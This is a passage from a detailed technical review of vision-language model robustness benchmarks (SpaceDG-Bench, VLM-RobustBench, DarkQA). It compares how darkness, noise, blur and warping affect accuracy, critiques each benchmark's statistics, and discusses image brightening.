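The order depends partly on the severity settings, and VLM-RobustBench, with other settings and questions, arrives at a different one.

Distortion hardly affected the models, even though it moves objects near the edge of the frame, which should hurt a model that calculates distances from exact positions in the image. Perhaps the errors were too small to affect the scores, or perhaps the models judge distance by rougher cues, such as which objects are in the room and roughly how large they look. Everything in a distorted picture is still visible, and the models seem to depend more on that than on exact positions.

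Zhou and colleagues rank the degradations by a correlation instead of the mean drop. For each degradation they put all the clean scores and all the degraded scores into one list, label the clean ones 0 and the degraded ones 1, and calculate the correlation between label and score. Since the two groups are the same size, the result comes to

|r| = (mean drop / 2) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the whole list. A value of 0 means that the clean and degraded scores have the same average. A value of 1 would require every clean score to be identical, and every degraded score to be identical and different from the clean ones.

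This measure is flawed because it ignores which clean score belongs to which degraded score. Suppose two models score 40 and 60 on clean images, and each loses exactly 5 points. The standard deviation of the four scores (40, 60, 35, 55) is 10.3, so |r| is 2.5 / 10.3 = 0.24. If the models instead start at 49 and 51 and lose the same 5 points, the standard deviation is 2.7 and |r| is 0.93, only because the gap between the models is smaller. The 25 models' clean scores run from 28.4 to 63.1, and this spread pulls every correlation down.

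The authors name low light and haze as the most harmful degradations by this measure. The published scores clearly support ranking low light first, but give little support for ranking haze second. The correlations are about 0.65 for low light, 0.55 for defocus and 0.54 for haze, and the mean drops for defocus and haze are within a tenth of a point of each other.

### Which questions suffered

When calculated by question type, the same correlation is highest for questions about whether an object is present and how many there are, and lowest for questions about how the camera moved between two views. Multiple-choice questions were more sensitive than numerical ones. On their project page, Zhou and colleagues interpret this as damage to fine-grained perception more than to geometry.

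This makes sense physically. To count jackets, a model has to find each one, so missing a jacket hidden in shadow makes the count wrong. When a camera moves sideways, the whole picture shifts by the same amount whether it is sharp or blurred. Bad images may therefore cause more problems for a robot that searches a room for objects than for one that only tracks its own movement.

However, the camera questions might also look robust because the models were already poor at them. If a model mostly guesses how far the camera moved, haze can't make its guesses much worse, and numerical estimates that scored zero on the clean image can't score any lower. A no-image baseline for each type of question would help to separate real robustness from scores that had little room to fall, but the published baselines cover only the test as a whole.

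Some of the sensitivity of the presence and counting questions may also come from their ambiguous wording about what is "visible".

### How the answers went wrong

To see what happened in individual cases, Zhou and colleagues read the written reasoning of one model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They describe four types of error, which can occur together:

- Wrong degradation. The model took haze for over-exposure, then decided that the camera had moved more than 0.83 metres when it had moved less.
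- Distorted spatial relations. In two unfocused views of a shelving unit, the camera had turned right. The model answered that it had turned left.
- Artifacts taken for objects. In a heavily compressed picture with one jacket, the model counted two. The extra one was a dark shape near a guitar.
- Guessing in poor visibility. The model noted that it could hardly see, and then gave a definite answer anyway.

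In one especially clear low-light example of guessing, the question was whether the picture contained a white ceiling with a rectangular fluorescent light and a circular smoke detector. It did not, and the model correctly answered no when shown the clean image. When shown the dark image, it answered yes. It wrote that the scene was hard to make out but that it could identify the "faint outlines" of a ceiling, a rectangular light fixture and a circular smoke detector, all of which were details from the question.

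In another dark picture, the model had to choose the longer of a microwave and a pillow. It had correctly chosen the pillow in the clean version, but now chose the microwave as "significantly larger". Both mistakes look like those of a model that relies mainly on the text. If that is common, it would explain why Qwen3-VL-8B's low-light score is so close to its score without images.

Zhou and colleagues give examples of the four types of error but no counts, so it is unclear how common this one is. The examples also come from a prompt that told the model to name the degradation before answering, which has effects of its own. In errors labelled "wrong degradation", the misidentification may also be a coincidence rather than the cause. In the haze example, the model based its answer on the size of the kitchen furniture and the change in perspective. That reasoning doesn't depend on whether the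 picture was hazy or over-exposed, so the model might well have given the same wrong answer if it had named the degradation correctly.

### The human testers

The human scores come from 900 of the 9,918 degraded question instances, 100 for each degradation. To check that this subset was representative, Zhou and colleagues compared 13 models' scores on the subset and on the full test. The two scores differed by 0.83 points on average and by 1.8 at most. This is good support for the overall human score, but weaker support for the scores on individual degradations, each of which is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of about 5 points. The testers' scores of 69.0 with water droplets and 67.0 with distortion are effectively tied, while their 50.9 with motion blur is clearly lower.

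One group of people saw the clean images and a different group saw the degraded ones. This prevented anyone from remembering an answer from the clean version, but the 20.9-point drop also includes any difference in skill or patience between the groups. The distortion results suggest that such a difference may matter, because distortion leaves everything visible and lowered the models' scores by only 1.5 points, yet it lowered the testers' by 13.4. Over-exposure lowered the models' scores by 3.5 points and the testers' by 24.6. Bad images surely made the task harder for people, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

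On clean images, the testers scored 90.2% on multiple-choice questions, 61.2% on questions that asked for a number, and 48.1% on questions that asked for a list of an object's three dimensions. Under mean relative accuracy, a score of 0.6 on a single answer corresponds to an error between 20% and 25%, such as judging a two-metre sofa to be 2.4 metres long. Errors in the reference measurements may also account for some of the lost marks. The human average of 80.4 is therefore a poor guide to the highest score a careful measuring system could reach.

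Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best model, trailed the human testers by 17.3 points on clean images but by only 4.6 on the degraded subset, where it scored 54.9 to their 59.5. The testers may have been at a disadvantage in low light, because a model receives pixel values as numbers, including differences too faint to see on an ordinary screen. A tester who could turn up the brightness might have scored higher than 51.7 on the low-light images.

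People also had more points to lose. If a person would score about 35 without the images, as GPT-5.4 did, the testers lost 20.9 of the 45.4 points they gained from seeing the images, or 46%. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about the same share but started from a much lower score.

### From the test to a mix of images

Suppose that 30% of a robot's images are as dark as those in the test and the rest are clean. Qwen3-VL-32B would then score

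0.7 × 55.0 + 0.3 × 36.8 = 49.5

so its clean score of 55.0 would overstate its performance by about 5.5 points. GPT-5.4, with the same mix, would go from 50.3 to about 48.0. Its disadvantage would shrink from 4.7 points to 1.6, and it would draw level if about 45% of the images were dark.

These figures apply to a robot that faces the same mix of questions as the test and equally dark images. Images from a night patrol in an unlit warehouse might be nearly that dark. In a home with the curtains drawn, the model would probably lose much less than 18 points on each dim image, and GPT-5.4 might never catch up.

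## Why VLM-RobustBench ranks the degradations differently

On SpaceDG-Bench, low light did the most harm and lens distortion almost none. The ranking is nearly the reverse in VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues released in March 2026. Strong darkening lowered its models' accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while irregular warping lowered it by about 25. VLM-RobustBench concludes that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile." The word "spatially" refers to the kind of damage that lowered accuracy, which moved or scrambled parts of the picture. Most of the benchmark's questions have nothing to do with distance or direction.

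### The images and questions

Saxena and colleagues changed each image in 49 ways. Of these changes, 42 have three strengths (low, mid and high) and the other seven, such as greyscale and mirror flips, have only one, for a total of 133 settings. Besides the noise, blur, weather and compression familiar from ImageNet-C, the changes include rotation, blocked-out areas, colour shifts, watermarks and borders. They were all applied to a finished picture, so the fog, for example, does not thicken with distance.

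The 11 open models come from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3) and have 4 to 30 billion parameters. The averages below cover the nine that answer directly with a letter. The other two, "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, write out their reasoning first. For a later version of the paper at the ICML 2026 conference, Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reported the same main results.

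VLM-RobustBench uses a one-fifth sample of two existing multiple-choice tests. MMBench supplied 869 questions on everyday picture understanding, and MMMU-Pro supplied 532 exam-style questions on subjects such as economics and pharmacy. Among the MMBench categories, image style and attribute comparison had the largest average drops, at 5.3 points each, and none of the five worst-hit categories was about position.

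MMBench depends on its images much more than MMMU-Pro does. On MMBench the nine models averaged 88% with clean images and 41.5% with none, a visual gain of 46.7 points. On MMMU-Pro they averaged 36% and 24%, a gain of 11.9. A model that loses about 12 points on MMMU-Pro is therefore doing as badly as it would without the image, so its drops look small even when it gets almost nothing from the image. The strongest "upsample" setting lowered scores by 30.7 points on MMBench and 8.7 on MMMU-Pro, but as a share of the visual gain (the relative corruption error), those drops were 66% and 73%.

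The thinking models show the same effect. Qwen3-VL-8B lost at most 9.0 points on MMMU-Pro under any setting, while its thinking version lost up to 23.1. The thinking version's score had more room to drop because it started at 50.0%, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary version.

### What did the damage

The drops on MMBench for the two families with the fullest published results were:

| Change | Qwen3-VL: low / mid / high | InternVL3.5: low / mid / high |
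|---|---|---|
| Upsample | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Elastic warping pushes neighbouring parts of the picture in different directions. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels and then blurs the result, so the picture looks as if it were seen through frosted glass. Even the mildest setting of glass blur lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average.

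The figure of 1.6 points for strong darkening is less certain. Saxena and colleagues give it as the average over nine models, but their breakdown by family lists 3.99 for Qwen3-VL, which would leave an average of 0.4 for the other six. The 3.99 is probably wrong, because a drop can't be larger than the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and that share averaged 3.1% for the three Qwen models. It averaged 4.2% for all nine models, so strong darkening lowered accuracy by at most about half as much as mild glass blur did.

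### What "upsample" probably does

Molmo2-8B lost 33.9 points on upsampled images, the largest drop in the study. This is strange, because upsampling enlarges an image and should not remove anything from it. The appendix describes the operation only as "interpolation", with scale factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, so it is unclear whether the program then crops the enlarged image, shrinks it back or passes it to the model at full size.

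Enlargement alone is unlikely to explain Gemma 3's 32.1-point loss. The model normally resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels before encoding it, so a picture that arrived six times too large would look much as it did before. The program may instead shrink the picture to a sixth of its size and then enlarge it, which would destroy detail. However, the separate "downsample" setting shrinks pictures to 15%, slightly less than a sixth, and lowered Gemma's score by only 8.8 points.

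Cropping fits the results much better. If the program enlarges a picture by a factor of 6 and then crops it to the original size around the center, the model sees 1/36 of the scene, or about 3%. At a factor of 3 it sees 11%, and at 1.5 it sees 44%. The average drops of 30.7, 15.7 and 3.2 points are about what one would expect from losing that much of the picture.

Saxena and colleagues instead name interpolation artifacts as a primary cause of failure. If the program does crop the image, the models failed mostly because what the question asked about was no longer in the frame, and the largest number in the study is not evidence of fragility. Cropping would also weaken a summary figure for MMBench, where spatial or resampling changes account for 38 of the 58 cases (66%) in which one model lost more than ten points under one setting. Upsampling alone accounts for 18 of those cases, and without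 them the share falls to 20 of 40, or 50%.

Elastic warping still causes drops of 23 to 29 points for every model, so VLM-RobustBench's general conclusion has some support even without the upsampling result.

### Flipped pictures, unflipped answers

Mirroring the picture lowered MMBench scores by 6.9 points, and turning it upside down lowered them by 10.3, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 other changes caused at their strongest. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that models have a strong bias toward upright images.

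Some of these "errors" may be correct answers. VLM-RobustBench keeps the question and stored answer fixed when it flips an image, and it describes no step that removes or corrects questions whose answers a flip would change. If a mug stands to the left of a laptop, a mirror flip puts it on the right, and a model that describes what it sees is marked wrong. Turning the picture upside down does the same to "above" and "below". MMBench has categories of questions on spatial relationships and object location.

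Colour inversion, which lowered scores by 10.1 points, has the same flaw. It turns a red car cyan, so "red" is no longer the right answer to a question about its colour.

The published results don't show how much of each drop comes from this. Some of the difficulty is surely real, because upside-down photographs are rare in training data and mirrored text is hard to read. Separating the two effects would require repeating the test with the affected questions removed, or with their answers flipped too.

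### When a stronger setting does less harm

Glass blur did less harm at higher settings, and Saxena and colleagues found many smaller cases like this. For every combination of model and image change, they checked whether the accuracy drop shrank from low to mid severity or from mid to high. It did in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They write that these reversals "reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance", because they fixed the random seeds so that each image receives the same damage every time.

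That argument doesn't work. A fixed seed means that the same 532 questions will give the same result again. It doesn't show whether a different 532 questions would put the three strengths in the same order, which is what sampling variance concerns.

Chance alone would produce many violations. If a change has no effect at any strength, the three drops differ only by luck. They can fall in six orders, only one of which runs from smallest to largest, so about 83% of such cases would count as violations (somewhat fewer with ties). Many of the changes do have almost no effect. At low strength, 80% of the cases on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro lower the score by a point or less.

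The flip rates allow a rough estimate of the noise. At low strength on MMMU-Pro, 2.16% of answers went from right to wrong on average and 1.74% from wrong to right. The standard error of one model's drop is then about

√((0.0216 + 0.0174) / 532) = 0.9 points

On MMBench, which has 869 questions and steadier answers, it is about 0.6 points. A violation of less than a point or two is therefore weak evidence, but the test counts even a one-question difference as a violation.

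The samples also seem to be smaller than stated. Qwen3-VL-4B's clean score on MMMU-Pro is 31.5%, which is impossible with the stated 532 questions, since 167 right answers would give 31.4% and 168 would give 31.6%. All nine clean scores fit 324 questions. On MMBench, they fit 853 questions but not the stated 869. VLM-RobustBench does not explain the difference. With 324 questions, the standard error on MMMU-Pro rises to 1.1 points.

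The noise may also explain why Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher with damaged images than with clean ones in 74% of the settings on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues see this as confirmation that the model hardly uses the images there. But the average gain was only about half a point, or less than two questions out of 324. All 133 comparisons use the same clean run, so if the model was unlucky on two questions in that run, most of the damaged versions would look like improvements.

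Glass blur is a more convincing exception. From low to mid severity, the accuracy drop it caused shrank for eight of the nine models on MMBench and for all nine on MMMU-Pro. This pattern is too consistent to dismiss, although the nine results aren't independent, because the models saw the same questions with the same damage.

The cause may be the severity scale. For glass blur, the appendix lists only the blur width, which grows from 0.5 to 1.3. If the amount of pixel swapping stays the same, a wider blur would smooth over the scrambled pixels and could make the picture easier to use, so the "high" setting could be milder than the lower ones.

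The study's most prominent comparison, mild glass blur against strong darkening, has a similar problem. "Low" and "high" only have a meaning within one type of damage, so they can't be compared across types. The result shows that this level of blur was harder for the models than this level of darkening. Saxena and colleagues call it a paradox because the dark picture looks worse to a person, but they ran no human test, so we don't know which picture people would find harder to answer questions about. Their advice not to judge by eye which images a model can handle is still sound, because an engineer who does so will often be wrong.

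### The patch hypothesis

Scrambling an image's pixels hurts a model more than darkening the image. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because the vision encoder learned from patches whose contents were in their normal places. Glass blur and elastic warping rearrange those contents, so the encoder may produce vectors unlike any from its training. Darkening and compression leave the contents of each patch in place.

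VLM-RobustBench presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it. The pattern of drops is consistent with it, but also with other explanations. For example, scrambling also makes small print and thin outlines unreadable, which would hurt a model with any kind of encoder.

VLM-RobustBench's own results put some limits on the patch explanation. A rotation of 30° moves most of the picture into different patches, yet rotation is not among the five most harmful changes for any model on MMBench. The same is true of shearing, perspective changes and combined rotation and scaling. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the strongest rotation must have lowered the score by less than 6 points, compared with 23 for the strongest elastic warping. If patches are the reason, the harm must come from disorder within a small area, because moving the area as a whole does little harm.

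One way to test the hypothesis would be to train two models that differ only in patch size, then test them on images with pixels scrambled over various distances. If the hypothesis is right, the distance that does the most harm should change with the patch size.

A less demanding test would be to look inside existing models. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the output of each stage of several older models to see where information gets lost. In LLaVA-NEXT, a classifier counted objects correctly from the encoder's output 94.4% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 81.2% of the time, so most of the loss in counting came after the encoder. For the arrangement of objects (above, below, left or right), they found that the encoder's output was already weak.

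One way to test the hypothesis would be to train such classifiers on clean images and then run them on glass-blurred ones. If they still worked, the encoder would be handling the scrambled patches, which would be evidence against the hypothesis. If they failed, the problem would be in the encoder, although the scrambled patches would be only one possible cause.

### The two rankings side by side

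The choice of models can't explain why the rankings differ, because both tests included Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The table compares the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families on the degradations that match most closely between the tests. The MMBench columns use the strongest setting and include each family's other model sizes.

| Degradation | Qwen3-VL, SpaceDG-Bench | Qwen3-VL, MMBench | InternVL3.5, SpaceDG-Bench | InternVL3.5, MMBench |
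|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 13.4 | at most 3.1 | 10.4 | at most 4.7 |
| JPEG compression | 4.9 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Low resolution | 8.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Lens distortion / elastic warping | 2.5 | 25.3 | 1.5 | 26.3 |

For JPEG compression, the settings are probably explanation enough. SpaceDG uses a quality of 2 to 5, and VLM-RobustBench never goes below 20.

The shrinking percentages can also mislead, because the final size depends on the original width. SpaceDG shrinks its images to 2–5% of their width and VLM-RobustBench to 15%, but a SpaceDG frame 1,920 pixels wide ends up 77 pixels wide at 4%, and a web picture 500 pixels wide ends up 75 pixels wide at 15%. Depending on the original pictures, the two settings could be about equally severe, and the drops in the table are of similar size.

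Darkness is the most interesting case, because there too the settings are closer than they look. SpaceDG keeps 0.3–0.5% of the light, and VLM-RobustBench keeps 10% of the "brightness". Zhou and colleagues reduce the light itself, however, while ordinary image software multiplies the stored pixel values, which are not proportional to light. If Saxena and colleagues used the ordinary method, their setting corresponds to

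0.1^2.2 = 0.006

or about 0.6% of the light. A white wall would have a pixel value of about 26 out of 255 in their images and 18 to 23 in SpaceDG's. Such a small difference in darkness can hardly account for a drop of 13 points in one test and 3 or less in the other.

Noise is a more likely explanation. SpaceDG's dark images contain simulated sensor grain. Because VLM-RobustBench darkens its images without adding grain, every edge remains at a tenth of its original contrast, and a model that receives exact pixel values may still be able to use it. The model can no longer do this once the grain is as strong as the edges. Neither SpaceDG nor VLM-RobustBench tests its dark images both with and without noise, so their results can't be used to measure this effect.

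The questions are probably another reason the rankings differ. Many SpaceDG questions depend on finding a particular object, while many MMBench questions require only the gist of a picture, such as whether it is a photograph or an oil painting. The gap between the two benchmarks is just as wide in relative corruption error, which corrects for what a model could guess without the image but not for how much detail a question needs. Low light erased 51% and 83% of the visual gain for the two models with a baseline on SpaceDG-Bench, while darkening erased at most 9% on MMBench, averaged over the nine models.

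Haze follows the same pattern as darkness. It lowered models' scores on SpaceDG-Bench by about 9 points, but fog is not among the five most harmful changes for any model in VLM-RobustBench, even at full strength. SpaceDG's haze hides distant objects almost completely, while VLM-RobustBench's fog filter affects near and far objects equally.

The two studies used "warping" to mean different things. Lens distortion moves neighbouring pixels together, so a chair bends slightly but remains recognisable, and text stays readable. Strong elastic warping separates neighbouring pixels. Rotation and shearing had little effect on MMBench, which supports this explanation because the models and questions were the same as for elastic warping.

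The ranking also depends on how strong the distortion is. At its lowest setting, elastic warping lowered the scores of the two families in the table by only 0.8 points, less than the average drop of 1.5 points that lens distortion caused in SpaceDG's 25 models. The studies therefore don't disagree about mild warping. Hardly any camera produces distortions like the strongest elastic setting, except perhaps when filming through rippling water, so the SpaceDG result is more useful for a robot with a fisheye lens.

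### How to make a fair comparison

The two rankings are compatible, but neither shows which degradation is worst in general. A test of that would have to use the same images, questions, prompts and models for every degradation. It would also have to recompute the right answer whenever a change to the image moves or removes something, and record a no-image baseline for each type of question.

It should then vary one property at a time. For darkness, it should use several light levels, each with and without sensor noise. For warping, it should move pixels by the same average distance in two versions, smoothly in one and irregularly in the other.

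The hardest part is to decide when two different kinds of damage are equally severe. One option is to choose settings that lower human accuracy by the same amount. The SpaceDG results give a rough idea of how much this would change the ranking. Dividing the models' average drop by the human testers' drop gives:

| Degradation | Model drop / human drop |
|---|---|
| Water droplets | 0.60 |
| Defocus | 0.50 |
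| Low resolution | 0.46 |
| Low light | 0.42 |
| Haze | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.27 |
| JPEG compression | 0.21 |
| Over-exposure | 0.14 |
| Distortion | 0.11 |

Low light falls from first to fourth. Each drop in human performance is based on only 100 degraded answers, so the order near the top could easily change with more testers, though distortion would probably stay at or near the bottom.

Another option is to match settings by how often they occur. For example, a benchmark could use the level of darkness that 5% of a working robot's frames exceed and the level of blur that 5% exceed. The resulting ranking would be more useful to someone choosing a model for that robot, but it might not hold for a different robot.

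Either version would need many questions. If a degradation changes the result on 15% of them, the drop measured on 1,102 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Cutting that to half a point, enough to separate degradations as close as haze and motion blur on SpaceDG-Bench, would take about 6,000 questions.

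## What DarkQA shows about dark rooms and image brightening

*DarkEQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) includes two versions of every dark picture, one with sensor noise and one without. Its results can therefore separate the harm caused by noise from the harm caused by darkness itself, which those of SpaceDG and VLM-RobustBench could not. With about half a percent of the normal light, six open models lost 10 points on average without noise and 21 with it.

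The team later revised the paper and renamed the test *DarkQA*. IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters, a peer-reviewed journal, has accepted the revision, according to KAIST's *One paper has been accepted!* (2026). The revision adds a comparison with real photographs, a human test and three more ways to brighten images. The per-model scores below come from the 2025 version, because the revision shows them only as curves.

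### Five kinds of question, one of them spatial

The pictures come from HM3D-Sem, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings with labelled objects. A person steered a virtual camera through 52 of these scenes, and the team kept a frame every couple of seconds, 3,911 in all. A program then wrote about 9,400 multiple-choice questions from the object labels and the depth of each pixel, without any help from a language model. They fall into five families:

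- room type, such as bedroom or kitchen
- room affordance, such as whether the room is suitable for sleeping
- object recognition, such as whether there is a cushion in the image
- object attribute, which here means colour
- closest object, chosen from a list

Only the last family, which asks for the closest object, is spatial. The program writes one of these questions only if the view contains at least two suitable objects (walls and flat things don't count) and the nearest is clearly nearer than the next. A model has to order objects by depth, but not estimate a distance in metres or combine two views. DarkQA therefore mostly measures what a model can make out in dark images. Spatial reasoning depends on that, but a lower DarkQA score is only indirect evidence of worse spatial reasoning.

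### Why the team darkened raw data

A camera compresses the bright end of the range (gamma compression), so the pixel values in a finished picture are not proportional to light. To make the noise-free version, Park and colleagues undid this compression before dimming the picture.

Noise is harder to imitate because each point on the sensor records only one colour, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring points. An error at one red point therefore spreads into a small coloured blotch, whereas noise added to a finished picture would look like separate dots.

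The team therefore added noise to reconstructed sensor data, using a model that Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, had fitted to real cameras. It has four parts:

- Shot noise is another name for the photon noise in SpaceDG. Even a perfect sensor can't avoid it, as *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) points out.
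- Read noise is in SpaceDG too, but here it has more extreme values than a bell curve would, and adds a slight colour tint.
- Row noise shifts all the pixels in a row by the same random amount, which produces faint horizontal stripes.
- Quantization noise comes from rounding.

Researchers still use these four parts. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) lists the same four but models the read noise with an ordinary bell curve.

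### One picture at a sixty-fourth of the light

DarkQA has five levels of darkness, which remove 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops of light. Each stop halves the light, so level 3 leaves 1/2^6 = 1/64, or 1.6%. Suppose a pale wall has a pixel value of 200 and an armchair in front of it has 60. For the wall, the noise-free calculation is:

(200 / 255)^2.2 = 0.586

0.586 / 64 = 0.00916

0.00916^(1/2.2) × 255 = 30

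The armchair ends up at 9. The gap between the two has shrunk from 140 to 21, but it is still there.

For the noisy version, the program converts the finished picture back to sensor data. It divides the signal by a random factor between 100 and 300, adds shot noise, and multiplies the result by the same factor. If the wall has a sensor value of 10,000, the factor is 200, and each electron released by light counts for 2 units, the sensor collects 10,000 / 200 / 2 = 25 electrons, with a typical error of √25 = 5, or 20%. Multiplying by 200 again gives the wall's pixels values of about 10,000 ± 2,000. The program then adds the other three kinds of noise and converts the data back into a picture, dividing the light by 64 along the way. Ignoring the colour steps, the wall's pixels in the final picture vary between about 27 and 33.

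DarkQA adds the noise before it dims the image, which matters for reading the results. The paper gives the same range of factors, 100 to 300, for every level. That range corresponds to 6.6 to 8.2 stops, which suits level 4. The noise is far too strong for level 1, where the room has lost only two stops, and a little too weak for level 5. However, Park and colleagues call the noise "level-dependent", so the program may make an adjustment that the paper doesn't describe.

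### How close the match to real photographs was

For the revised version, the team tested the method on LLRGBD-real, a set of indoor photographs paired in normal and low light, all taken with one model of Intel depth camera. They darkened each normal-light photograph by the same amount with and without the noise model, and compared both results with the real low-light photograph.

The pixel values improved only slightly. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel error, rose from 25.39 to 26.06 decibels, which means the typical error fell from about 14 levels out of 255 to about 13. SSIM, which measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical pictures, rose from 0.757 to 0.785. The noise matched much better. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, fell from 14.8 to 3.3.

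Plain dimming is easy to beat on that last measure because it adds no noise. The remaining pixel error is also large relative to the brightness of dark pictures, since even a pure white wall only reaches 38 at level 3. Part of this error may arise because DarkQA dims every part of the view equally, whereas in a real room, light from the corridor casts new shadows when someone switches off the ceiling lamp.

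The comparison involved only images, so it can't show whether models would answer the same way on real dark photographs as on synthetic ones. *EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, with questions about matching day and night videos.

### Accuracy by light level

These are the percentages of correct answers. Guessing would give 33.35%.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
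|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light remaining | 100% | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.55% | 0.2% |
| **Without noise** | | | | | | |
| Average of six open models | 73.0 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 47.8 |
| **With noise** | | | | | | |
| Average of six open models | 73.0 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 66.9 | 64.4 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 75.7 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 41.3 |
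| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.1 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.9 | 68.5 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 31.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.8 | 66.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 | 46.1 | 31.8 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 74.8 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 63.3 | 55.4 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.6 | 57.4 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 39.3 |

Without noise, the first four stops of darkening barely affected the models' scores. After that, the loss accelerated from 1.5 points per stop between levels 2 and 3 to about 4 and then 10. Scores did not collapse suddenly, although InternVL3.5-8B came close, losing 21 points between levels 4 and 5.

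With noise, the models already lost 6 points at level 1, almost all of it because of the noise. That noise is typical of a much darker room, so this figure is probably too high for a room with a quarter of its usual light. The real drop should be between 0.3 and 6 points, and it is probably near the lower end for a camera with a decent sensor.

SpaceDG's low-light setting keeps 0.3–0.5% of the light, which puts it between DarkQA's levels 4 and 5, where the models lost the most accuracy per stop. A robot in a room that is only dim would be in the range where accuracy changes little as the light drops.

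The noise-free scores also help explain why darkness did so little harm in VLM-RobustBench, which adds no noise to its dark images. Its darkest setting is about as dark as DarkQA's level 4, and the Qwen3-VL family lost at most 3.1 points there. At level 4, the two Qwen3-VL models in DarkQA lost 7.3 and 11.0 points without noise, and 18.8 and 23.4 with it. Noise therefore accounts for a large part of the gap between the benchmarks. The rest presumably comes from the questions, since DarkQA has many about colours and single objects.

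Scores on clean pictures did not reliably predict scores in the dark. Excluding LLaVA-1.6, the oldest open model, the models scored within 3 points of each other on clean pictures but were spread across 28 points at darkness level 5. GPT-4o ranked third on clean pictures and first at every level of darkness. Model size had a mixed effect, as it did on SpaceDG-Bench. The larger Qwen3-VL model lost more than the smaller one, while the larger InternVL3.5 model lost less. None of these models is from 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well handle darkness better.

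### Which questions failed

Park and colleagues plot the results by question family without giving the figures. Accuracy declined steadily in most families. It fell below the score of GPT-4 answering from the text alone at level 5 for room type and at levels 4 and 5 for colour. They don't report this for the closest-object questions, the only spatial family, so those seem to have held up better than the colour questions. This is plausible, because outlines can still show which object is closer when the colours have gone.

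The revised paper adds that, at level 5, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B answered "black" to 87.7% of the colour questions, although black was correct for only 15.0%. At least 72.7% of its answers to these questions were therefore wrong. It answered "living room" to 67.0% of the room-type questions, about twice as often as that was correct.

On object recognition, LLaVA-OneVision missed 89.36% of the objects that were present but reported only 4.96% of those that were absent. If half the correct answers were "yes", it would have scored 53%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake with the ceiling light in SpaceDG. A robot that behaves like LLaVA-OneVision would report an empty floor when a chair is in the way, which is more dangerous than reporting a chair that isn't there.

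### What brightening did

The obvious remedy is to brighten the picture before the model sees it. Low-light enhancement programs do this with neural networks that also try to remove noise. The 2025 paper tested one of them, DarkIR, on the six open models. These are their average scores:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, dark | 72.7 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 47.8 |
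| No noise, after DarkIR | 70.9 | 71.7 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| Noise, dark | 66.7 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 37.4 |
| Noise, after DarkIR | 62.0 | 57.4 | 53.9 | 58.7 | 61.5 |

On noisy pictures, DarkIR lowered scores by 5 to 8 points at darkness levels 1 to 3, but raised them by 7 points at level 4 and 24 at level 5. All six models followed this pattern. On pictures without noise, DarkIR did little harm at any level, and at level 5 it recovered 21 of the 25 points lost to darkness. Those nearly black pictures evidently still held most of the information, but the models had not been able to use it.

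The revised paper adds three other brightening programs, RetinexFormer, ZeroDCE and RUAS. Park and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the program and the light level, and that none of the four programs restores accuracy to what it was in good light. They do not rank the programs in the text, so only DarkIR's gains and losses are clear.

Although level 5 is darker than level 3, the models scored 7.6 points higher on brightened pictures from level 5. If the noise is the same at both levels, the level 3 picture contains all the information in the level 5 picture and more, so the difference must come from DarkIR. Park and colleagues suspect that enhancement programs suit certain levels of darkness better than others. One could test this by darkening a level 3 picture by another three stops before giving it to DarkIR. If their explanation is right, the score should go up.

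A robot should brighten only the darkest pictures. Its software could measure the average brightness of each frame and apply DarkIR from about level 4 to the darkest level. On the averages above, the largest drop from clean accuracy would then be 14 points instead of 36. The best switching point would depend on how much noise the camera produces.

### Why a better-looking picture can score lower

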